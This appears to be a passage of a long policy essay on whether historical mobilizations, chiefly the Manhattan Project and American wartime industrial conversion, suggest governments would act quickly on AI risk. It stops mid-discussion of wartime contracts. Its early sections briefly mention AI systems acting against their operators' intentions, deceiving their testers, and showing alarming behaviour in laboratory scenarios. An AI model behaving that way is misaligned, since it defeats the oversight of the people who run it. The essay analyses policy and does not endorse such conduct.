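# Wartime and emergency mobilizations as precedents for a rapid state response to AI

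## The argument from fast mobilizations

In a mobilization, a state rapidly redirects money, labour, firms or legal powers towards one urgent aim. The best-known examples date from the Second World War, but governments have done similar things in banking panics, epidemics and environmental emergencies. People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree over whether these episodes help predict how governments will treat AI. Some expect officials to delay until it is too late. Others think governments look slow only until a danger is plain, and that past emergencies are a reason to expect quick action on AI.

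The companies at the centre of the dispute are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Training takes a great deal of compute, or arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter such an "open-weight" model. The two dangers that matter most here are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. That worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and for superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

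Put as premises, the optimistic case runs:

1. States have acted fast when the stakes of a danger became clear to them.
2. The stakes of AI will become clear to states.
3. So states will probably act fast on AI.

A "fast" mobilization can mean that little time passed between a credible warning and a binding decision, or between that decision and its result. A state can be slow in one and quick in the other.

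The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the stakes of AI will be clear. The first premise is easy to grant in a weak form, since some governments have moved quickly, but it applies only when the stakes were clear. "Clear" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it meant, in the past, that officials could describe the danger, agreed that it was serious and still had time to act, then general unease about AI would not meet that standard, and neither would a perfect understanding that came too late.

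Even someone who grants both premises can resist the conclusion, because it rests on an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that such arguments use accepted similarities between two systems to support the claim that they share a further one, and that this support is usually only a matter of degree. To separate better analogies from worse ones, Paul Bartha's dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's principle that the known similarities must be causally connected to the inferred one. A precedent must therefore resemble the present case in the features that caused the result. Suppose the American government moved quickly in 2008 because its central bank already had emergency lending powers. Then whether any agency has comparable powers over AI matters far more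 than the fact that both situations are frightening.

### Who has made the argument

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) called the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming "sleepwalk bias". His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin, and the Y2K computer bug. He proposed that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because forecasters mix up predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what will happen unless somebody acts). If a warning leads people to avert the disaster, it looks like a bad prediction in hindsight.

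His claim was a modest one. The bias was a reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risk, to set against whatever reasons pointed the other way, and he allowed that people who study such risks may already have corrected for it. After commenters brought up the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis, he added a list of circumstances in which sleepwalking is more likely:

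- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen at all, or the people who matter cannot easily observe it. He named the financial crisis here and, possibly, AGI.
- People can see it, but it is not vivid enough, to voters especially, to displace more immediate concerns. Climate change was his example.
- Conflict or free-riding stands in the way, as in 1914 and again with climate change.
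- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

Speed, uncertainty and low salience keep people from noticing a disaster in time, and conflict and technical difficulty keep them from acting on it. The post that introduced the optimists' term therefore also contains a fair outline of the case against them.

The financial crisis is an awkward item on that list because optimists cite it too. Regulators and bankers mostly failed to see the collapse coming, but governments then reacted very quickly. A state can respond quickly to harm that has already begun and still be bad at prevention, and if the first serious loss of control over an AI system were irreversible, only prevention would help. Another commenter observed that testing whether sleepwalk bias exists would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble. The famous mobilizations are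 not a representative sample either, since people remember them largely because they worked.

By November 2023, optimists could cite recent events. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, objected that many stories about AI risk assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would do nothing serious until too late. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit, hearings in Congress and a public statement in which prominent scientists warned of extinction. All of this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He expected AI to improve visibly over years, giving officials time to study its failures, and he expected them to listen to competent experts often enough. He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful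 models, such as rigorous tests in a simulation or a separate "lie detector" model. The forecast is loose because "sensible" is open to interpretation. Barnett had in mind regulation that tightens as systems grow stronger rather than an emergency mobilization, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about an absence of rules.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that Washington would seem to be asleep on AI and then act all at once, as it had over Covid-19 and in the Second World War. The prediction appears in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and relies heavily on his memory of early 2020. At the end of February almost nobody in authority seemed to him to take the virus seriously; within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He called that response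 "late, crude, blunt", and he expected another like it: some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs merging into it more or less voluntarily and Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the trigger to be a growing consensus among scientists and officials, perhaps hastened by a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or by the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the atomic bomb project began badly, with officials giving the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 and making him wait months for it. In his precedents, then, the government moved quickly only after a long delay in deciding to act.

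The most careful recent version of this argument comes from Chatham House, a British research institute. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present, but that a crisis could make them possible by speeding up decisions and weakening those who would otherwise block them. From studies of the financial crisis, a 2017 ransomware attack and Covid-19, they conclude that a crisis is not enough by itself. The outcome also depends on how leaders frame the event, who has legitimate authority, which institutions already exist and whether the main players' incentives align. They note that in 2008 the harm fell on all the major economies at once and experts understood how it spread. An argument from precedent needs causal claims like these, but it is easy to imagine an AI crisis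 in which neither condition would hold.

### The pessimist's reply

A pessimist can accept that governments have mobilized in the past, as they did to build the atomic bomb and save the banks, and still argue that AI may have the features Schubert associated with sleepwalking: it may move too fast, look too uncertain until late, and divide the states that would have to cooperate.

The pessimist can cite Aschenbrenner on speed. He expects that once AI systems automate AI research, there will be a year in which the situation changes every week, and he doubts that regulation could keep up. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law might be debating systems that are two generations old.

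*Will there be warning shots?* is part of the online supplement (2025) to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the development of superintelligence. They doubt that there will be a clear warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid to officials and the public. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The alarming behaviour they had seen by August 2025 came in its least worrying form, in contrived laboratory scenarios and a small fraction of the time, so anyone inclined to dismiss it could. A real disaster would probably involve a much weaker system than the kind they fear most. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, developers might argue that the world urgently needed better AI for defence.

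They also doubt that governments learn from shocks, citing mainly Covid-19. Soares (2022) had already made this argument in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or lethal, even after a pandemic that killed millions. He therefore saw no reason to expect agreement on AI, where there is far more money to be made by continuing. Commenters replied with cases of strong government action, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the Y2K repairs and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. One reader noted that Covid-19 is a single example and suggested looking for the best precedents, judged by both their similarity to AI risk and the competence of the response. One candidate was the ban on chlorofluorocarbons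 (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Looking for such precedents seems the right way to make progress on the question, since one failure cannot show that governments always fail.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a deadlock between rivals, in which the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* they argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sign a treaty and help to enforce it. A leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of ruin might well race ahead. For them, then, the outcome depends on what leaders come to believe, which is the second premise again. I therefore think uncertainty is the most damaging of the three obstacles,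 if only because speed and rivalry are both harder to overcome when officials disagree about the situation they face.

Pessimists about AI also need not assume that the public will ignore the danger. Bensinger (2023) argues in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* that the case for catastrophe depends on strong claims about AI, especially about how hard alignment is (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), and on quite weak claims about society. If he is right, a state could act fast and still fail because nobody knew what to order. Those strong claims are disputed. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Any fast response would have to happen in that period.

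### Building and restraining

If Washington spent trillions of dollars on a national AGI project, Aschenbrenner's forecast would come true, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be appalled. The outcome Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would also count as fast state action on AI, so the argument's conclusion covers opposite policies.

A government can use state power to build something faster, such as a weapon, an aircraft or a vaccine, or to restrain an activity, such as making a chemical or training an AI model. When it wants to build, it can pay firms to help and count the aircraft as they leave the factory. When it wants to restrain, it has to impose losses on firms and satisfy itself that prohibited activity is not happening, including in places it cannot see. News that a rival is ahead is a reason to build faster, but it is also an argument for abandoning restraints on the government's own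 companies.

A shock can therefore spur a government to act without making it more likely to restrain AI. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress increased science funding, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. The forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites this increase as evidence that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out what it would take for a shock to produce restraint. The event would have to come early enough, be visceral and sudden, and surprise people. They would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy would have to be ready. Military successes are unlikely to cause such a backlash, since commanders who see AI speed up their targeting tend to want more of it.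 Cyberattacks and pandemics may not cause much more of one if governments respond by buying AI for defence. A record of governments building quickly is thus only weak evidence that they would restrain AI quickly.

Three features plausibly explain the speed of the historical cases, and restraint depends on them especially heavily. The first is a clear threat, which officials can describe and agree is serious. The second is a set of identifiable actors, so that the state knows whom to pay, command or forbid. The third is measurable compliance, which requires verification, or checking that another party keeps to a rule or agreement. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) uses similar features to choose among models of governance. He suggests that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit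 AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but widely accessible, he looks instead to the governance of genetic engineering.

Most of the evidence for testing the argument comes from four episodes. In the Manhattan Project, the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs by 1945. Between 1940 and 1945, the American government also converted much of the country's civilian industry to making aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states agreed to cut their production and use of CFCs and other chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. In 2008–2009, governments and central banks lent to financial firms, guaranteed their debts and bought stakes in them to stop a collapse of the banking system. The two wartime cases were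 mobilizations to build, and the Montreal Protocol is the one plain case of restraint. The bank rescues fit neither description well, since governments were spending money to keep existing firms in business.

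## The Manhattan Project

The United States dropped its first atomic bomb about six and a half years after chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides that time into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the previous three. People who cite the project as an example of fast state action usually mean those last three years, but the earlier years matter at least as much here because they show how long a government took to act on a warning that turned out to be right.

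### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, while living in London. If one neutron could set off a reaction that released two more, each of those could set off another, and the number of reactions would grow exponentially. He saw the military use at once and told very few people. He also patented the idea. Patents are normally public, but Szilard transferred his to the British Navy, which could keep it out of the public record, according to Grace's interview with a historian of nuclear secrecy, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not started looking for a working chain reaction in Britain, since his results might have given Germany the bomb first.

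For five years Szilard knew of no nuclear reaction that could sustain a chain reaction. Then, in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium. Ord notes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a uranium chain reaction within about a week. Szilard asked Fermi, in New York, and Joliot-Curie, in Paris, to keep quiet. Fermi agreed after some argument, but the Paris group published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939, and the second article showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed.

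This was a small attempt at restraint in a history otherwise about building the bomb. Szilard had no authority over the people he needed to persuade, and a single refusal was enough to spoil the plan. This happened under seemingly favourable conditions, since he had only a handful of people to persuade and a breach would show up in a journal.

He nonetheless has a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the risk. In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace examined whether that reputation was accurate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises her findings as showing that the secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best. It probably helped bring about later censorship, and it made physicists think harder about how others might use their work.

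### Two years of small grants

Szilard had more success with governments, at least at first. He persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939, that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany appeared to be supporting uranium research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, could not present the letter until 11 October. According to the official account, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about funding, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. His new Uranium Committee met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards.

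The president took ten days to set up a committee after hearing the case, but the committee was much slower. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for the experiments Fermi and Szilard were running at Columbia University. The first money, the $6,000 that Aschenbrenner complains about, arrived in February 1940.

The physics gave people good reasons to doubt that an atomic bomb was practical. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which ordinary chemical processes cannot separate from uranium-235 because the two are chemically identical. With the equipment of 1940, one mass spectrometer would have needed 27,000 years to separate a single gram. Fermi and Szilard were trying to avoid the need for separation with a "pile", a large stack of graphite and natural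 uranium that could sustain a slow chain reaction. A pile might drive a ship, but no aircraft could have carried one. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and Niels Bohr said that making one would mean turning the United States into one huge factory.

The threat was unclear because officials did not know whether anyone could build an atomic bomb in time for it to matter. No one doubted that it would be a disaster if Hitler had one.

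The organization of uranium research improved before the science did. In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush asked Roosevelt for a body that would put scientists to work on military research. Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes. The new National Defense Research Committee took over uranium research, which no longer depended on the armed forces for funds. But uranium had to compete with radar and anti-submarine warfare, and for security reasons Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the committee, including Szilard and Fermi, who understood the problem as well as anyone.

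By early 1941 scientists had a second possible route to a bomb. At Berkeley, Glenn Seaborg identified a new element, plutonium, and by May he had shown that one of its isotopes was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. A pile could turn plentiful uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists could then separate from the uranium because it is a different element. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory, complained to Bush's circle that Briggs was moving too slowly. Bush partly agreed and asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review.

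The reviewers, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, reported on 17 May 1941. They thought the country might have radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and a pile to power ships in three or four years. They could not say when a bomb would be ready, except that it would certainly not be before 1945. A second committee, on engineering, endorsed the report on 11 July and could promise no immediate applications. Bush found both reports disappointing. The forecast of no bomb before 1945 proved exactly right, but it gave him no grounds for spending a great deal of money.

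### The MAUD report

A few days later Bush received a draft from London that did. The British had set up the MAUD Committee in spring 1940, after two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, found that a small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 might explode with enormous force if the reaction used fast neutrons. Until then most people had imagined a bomb that ran on slow neutrons, because uranium-235 absorbs those most easily, but the heat in such a bomb would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. Ord observes that the American programme did not consider the fast-neutron approach for two years.

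The MAUD Committee (1941) proposed a bomb containing about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235, with the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT. Two pieces of uranium, each too small to explode by itself, would sit at opposite ends of a kind of double gun, and ordinary explosives would fire them together. The committee estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough material for three bombs a month, and that the first material could be ready by the end of 1943. The members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They conceded that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, and that even the smallest bomb would require most of the expense.

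The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the original report's influence to its concrete plans and to the standing of the scientists behind it, whom Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt all trusted. The original report was also a reminder that fission was a German discovery and that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been working on uranium since spring 1940. I think its estimate that a bomb needed only 25 lb of rare material mattered most. Officials could have ignored a bomb that needed tens of tons, but the lower figure meant they had to ask what a plant would cost and whether Germany was building one.

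Briggs also received the British findings, but he filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. When he discovered what had happened, he went straight to Lawrence, and both men began to press for action. The delay was confined to one part of the government, but that part was responsible for uranium. Bush and Conant already had their own copy of the findings and were strengthening the programme.

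Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, without waiting for a third American review that he had ordered to check the British figures. The president told him to move as fast as possible, but only on research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, and he would need new authorization before starting production. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) delivered the third review on 6 November. Its committee put the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain an explosive reaction, at between 2 and 100 kg of uranium-235. It expected that every possible effort would produce a significant number of bombs in three or four years, and it advised urgent development. It estimated that the separation plants would cost $50–100 million.

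| Date | Source of the estimate | Uranium required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, Paris | 44 tons, or 13 tons with a neutron reflector |
| February 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | "a pound or two" |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | About 25 lb (11 kg) |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–100 kg |
| August 1945 | The Hiroshima bomb as built | 64 kg, enriched to 80% uranium-235 |

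The Hiroshima bomb contained more than twice its critical mass, so the British estimate was reasonable. But Ord estimates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times what the MAUD Committee had projected. The committee's projected date was also about a year and a half too early. Roosevelt's government therefore committed itself partly because of a forecast that was less accurate about timing than the one that had disappointed Bush in May.

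Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. By 18 December, Lawrence had $400,000 for his separation work, more than sixty times Fermi's first grant. Roosevelt returned the November review on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK". In March, Bush told him that a bomb was possible in 1944, and Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". The MAUD report and American entry into the war came within five months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The October approval shows that the technical case was enough to get a serious investigation. It is much less certain that a country at peace would have gone on to build the plants.

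### How the project bought speed

In the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took charge and created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. General Leslie Groves became its head in September, and that month the project obtained an AA-1 procurement priority, which put its orders for scarce goods ahead of most other war production. Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb in December, the same month Fermi's pile in Chicago first sustained a chain reaction.

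On 16 July 1945 the Army exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. The response lag from Einstein's warning to the final decision was more than three years, and building a working bomb took about another two and a half. If the October 1941 approval counts as the decision, the response lag was still 26 months.

Groves and his colleagues saved time mainly by trying several methods instead of choosing one. At some point the Americans tried all four ways of separating uranium-235 that might work, as well as the plutonium route. Gaseous diffusion pumped a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter isotope crosses slightly more easily. Electromagnetic separation bent a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field, so that the lighter ones curved more sharply. These two methods each took roughly a quarter of the project's budget. Thermal diffusion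 came late and cost about 1%. Near the end of the project, engineers realised that the methods worked best at different levels of enrichment and ran them in series, which greatly improved the output.

Pursuing both the uranium and plutonium routes was expensive insurance. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. Haste also led to at least one bad choice. The Americans abandoned centrifuges, which spin a gas to separate the isotopes, after running into practical trouble with one basic design. Small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor innovations, and the centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives.

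The Army also built factories before the science was settled. About two-thirds of the money went on construction, and for the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the share was 89%. Work on that plant began in 1943, before anyone had produced a satisfactory barrier for it. The government took a larger risk on plutonium, committing to full-scale reactors at Hanford, Washington, when only microscopic samples of the element existed. In 1944, with Hanford well under way, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico found that plutonium from a reactor contained an isotope that would set off the reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. They had to compress the metal with precisely shaped explosives instead, which was one of the hardest technical problems of the project. Ord suggests that they might have abandoned plutonium if they had known of this difficulty at the start.

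The government hired companies that already knew how to build at the scale the project needed, so it did not have to create an industry from nothing. DuPont, the chemical company, designed, built and ran the Hanford plant for its costs and a fee of one dollar. Its engineers had experience that the physicists lacked, and they habitually left room for error. They gave the first reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had thought necessary. When the reactor started up in September 1944, a fission product began absorbing neutrons and shut it down within hours. The spare channels let DuPont add enough uranium to overcome this. Other large firms did similar work at Oak Ridge, where Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant and Union Carbide the gaseous diffusion plant.

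Secrecy also saved time by sparing the project a public argument about money. Stine's 2009 report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, describes how the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque, knowing almost nothing about what it was for. Secrecy failed to keep the bomb from other countries. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that an American project existed when well-known names vanished from the journals. Soviet spies later collected about 10,000 pages of material, which may have saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It tested its own bomb in 1949, after the two powers had failed to agree on international control.

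### What it cost

Stine puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 had been $148 million. Ord puts the cost at $1.83 billion, counting spending only up to August 1945 but including the cost of preparing the bombers. Spending on the project peaked in 1944 at 0.4% of GDP, the same peak share as the Apollo programme. Apollo lasted much longer and took a larger share of federal spending in its peak year, 2.2% compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project.

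In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, about one in a thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so around half a million people worked on it in total. This was large for a scientific project, but the entire programme cost only as much as nine days of the American war effort.

The shortage of physicists constrained the Manhattan Project more than money did. Scientific work took only about 8% of the budget, but the country had few physicists who were good enough, and other urgent projects such as radar were competing for them. Some were available only because Hitler had driven them out of Europe. A government can double a construction budget within months, but training a nuclear physicist takes years. Anyone who uses the project as a model should ask whether the people needed for the new task already exist and would agree to join.

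### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the project from Einstein's letter onwards and was the main reason many refugee scientists agreed to work on a weapon. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and he needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist involved, also could not assure him that the explosion would not spread uncontrollably. German scientists continued with smaller experiments, but Gosling judges that they were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

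Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, later saw a parallel between the Manhattan Project and the "missile gap". Intelligence agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 new evidence showed that it had four, while the United States had about forty. In both cases, able and well-meaning people urged their government to build weapons quickly because they believed that a ruthless rival was already doing so. On this argument, the main effect was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade for the atomic bomb. The lesson for AI would be that nobody should support a crash programme, such as an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, without good evidence that the rival is racing.

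One reply is that the Allies could not have known about the German decision, which came after Roosevelt approved serious research in October 1941 and urged speed in March 1942. By then, German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had started a secret project in 1939 and captured the world's main source of heavy water, a substance useful in reactors, when it invaded Norway. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so dangerous that even a modest chance of one was a strong reason to act.

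That seems right for the original decision. It is less convincing for 1943 and 1944, because the Allies did so little spying on the German programme. Ord finds this surprising, especially as they went to great trouble to sabotage the Norwegian plant. A scientific intelligence mission called ALSOS dispelled their fears in 1944, but the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning late that year that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist who left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity. By then the government was still at war with Japan and had to account for nearly two billion dollars of spending.

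A clear threat, one of the three features that plausibly explain fast action, was thus present mainly in the minds of those who acted. Their agreement about what they feared was enough to make them act, although they were wrong about how close the rival was to building a bomb. This suggests that officials do not need proof before they act, which is mildly encouraging for those who expect governments to respond to AI. Those who want restraint have less reason for encouragement, since the mistaken belief only made the Americans build faster.

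### A project the state owned

The Manhattan Project had the second feature, a set of identifiable actors, to an unusual degree. A few dozen leading physicists mattered most, and nearly all of them wanted to help. The government chose and paid its contractors, and it was the only customer. Stine uses this to explain why the project is a poor model for energy research, where a new technology has to succeed in the market and the goals often conflict. The Manhattan Project had a single goal that followed directly from the threat, and everyone would know whether it had been met.

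Compliance, the third feature, was hardly an issue because the government owned the sites and the product. Groves needed to know only whether a plant was producing uranium and whether his workers were keeping secrets. Nothing in the project shows that it could have verified a ban on the same work by private firms, let alone by other countries. The closest thing to such a ban was Szilard's earlier request that physicists not publish their fission research, which held for a few weeks.

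Ownership also meant that no one outside the project could hold it to any commitment. After the October 1941 meeting, Bush told the scientists to help make the bomb and not to discuss or suggest policy. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country clear terms and a chance to surrender. James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached the president.

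The scientists dealt with the most extreme safety question in the same closed setting. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb might become hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air, which could spread and destroy all life on Earth. Hans Bethe calculated that such a reaction would lose energy too quickly to sustain itself. Further calculations supported him, and the physicists went ahead with the Trinity test. They had taken the question seriously and were right, but only colleagues on the same project, working to the same deadline, had checked the answer. Teller and two others set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They still recommended more work, because the reasoning was complicated and had little experimental support.

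## The conversion of American industry, 1940–1945

The atomic bomb accounted for only a small part of American war spending. Much of the rest bought weapons from factories that had recently made cars, refrigerators and typewriters. BloombergQuint's *Roosevelt’s War Production Board Is a Model for the Coronavirus* puts production by the end of the war at nearly 300,000 warplanes, 100,000 tanks and 6,500 naval vessels. The United States made nearly two-thirds of the munitions the Allies used, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II*.

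President Roosevelt set the best-known target on 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. He asked Congress for enough capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. In 1939 the United States had built about 2,000 military aircraft.

| Year | Military aircraft built (approximate) | Military spending as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2% |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 11% |
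| 1942 | 48,000 | 31% |
| 1943 | 86,000 | just over 40% |
| 1944 | 96,000 | just over 40% |
| 1945 | under 50,000 | about 35% |

American factories came close to the target of 50,000 aircraft a year in 1942 and easily passed it in 1943. The time from setting the target to meeting it was therefore about two and a half years, roughly as long as it took to build the atomic bomb after Roosevelt's final approval.

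### A slow start

The War Department had been planning for industrial mobilization since 1921, as *Industrial Mobilization* records. Bernard Baruch, who had run the War Industries Board in the First World War, thought that in the next war the government should freeze prices and let one powerful agency decide who got what. In August 1939 Roosevelt appointed a War Resources Board of businessmen, who recommended such an agency and assured him that the country needed no more steel or aluminium capacity. He dissolved the board in November and filed its report away until after the war.

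*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the agencies that came next. In January 1941 the Office of Production Management replaced an advisory commission set up in May 1940. Roosevelt put both William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader, at its head and insisted that it did not matter which of them was in charge. By August 1941 Knudsen sat on a new board that supervised Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, and Nelson gave orders to Knudsen's own office.

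Many companies were reluctant too. After the First World War, critics had called industrial leaders "merchants of death" and a Senate committee had investigated them (Duncan 2017, reviewing Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation*). Owners worried that new arms plants would stand idle once the fighting stopped. Car makers, who made more than three million passenger cars in 1941, also did not want to give up their assembly lines during a boom.

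When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nineteen months after Roosevelt's speech, most of the mobilization was still to come. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5% of US defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by then. Factories had completed only one in twelve of the aircraft they would build over that period, and there was almost no rationing.

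Some of this delay was unavoidable. According to Coolidge Review's *The Private Sector Goes to War*, Knudsen told Roosevelt that refitting the factories and shipyards would take eighteen months. Even if the government ordered a plant promptly, it could not add to 1941 output if it opened in early 1942.

Rubber is a clearer case of poor preparation. The United States had practically no natural rubber, and *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes the danger of a shortage as widely foreseen. The government's options were to stockpile rubber, grow guayule (a desert shrub that yields rubber) or make synthetic rubber. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all the natural supply, and the United States was desperately short. *Full Tide of War*, part of the official history of the wartime government, describes how, as late as September, a committee under Baruch was urging the government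 to raise planned synthetic capacity from 800,000 to 1.1 million tons a year and put one man in charge of the programme.

Pearl Harbor ended the argument over whether to convert the economy. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board under Nelson, and in February the Board stopped civilian car production. According to BloombergQuint, within six months of the attack the government had issued military contracts worth as much as the previous year's entire gross national product. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the monthly output figures for abrupt changes in trend and found that munitions production as a whole sped up in January 1942. Combat and motor vehicles were an exception, probably because the Army could buy trucks straight from civilian production lines.

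The government mobilized industry to build for the war, but it also restricted industry by halting car production. The halt worked quickly because the government had only a handful of car makers to deal with, and none of them could have mass-produced cars in secret. The car makers also had war contracts to replace the business they lost. Under a limit on AI training, frontier developers would have no such replacement unless the government paid for one.

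### Contracts, factories and controls

A manufacturer that had never built a bomber could not quote a sensible price for one. The government therefore used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which it repaid a firm's allowable costs and added a fee agreed in advance. Suppose the two sides expect a bomber to cost $200,000 and settle on a fee of $10,000. If the bomber costs $260,000, the government pays $270,000. The firm cannot lose money on the extra costs or increase its fee by running them up, but it has little reason to keep them down.

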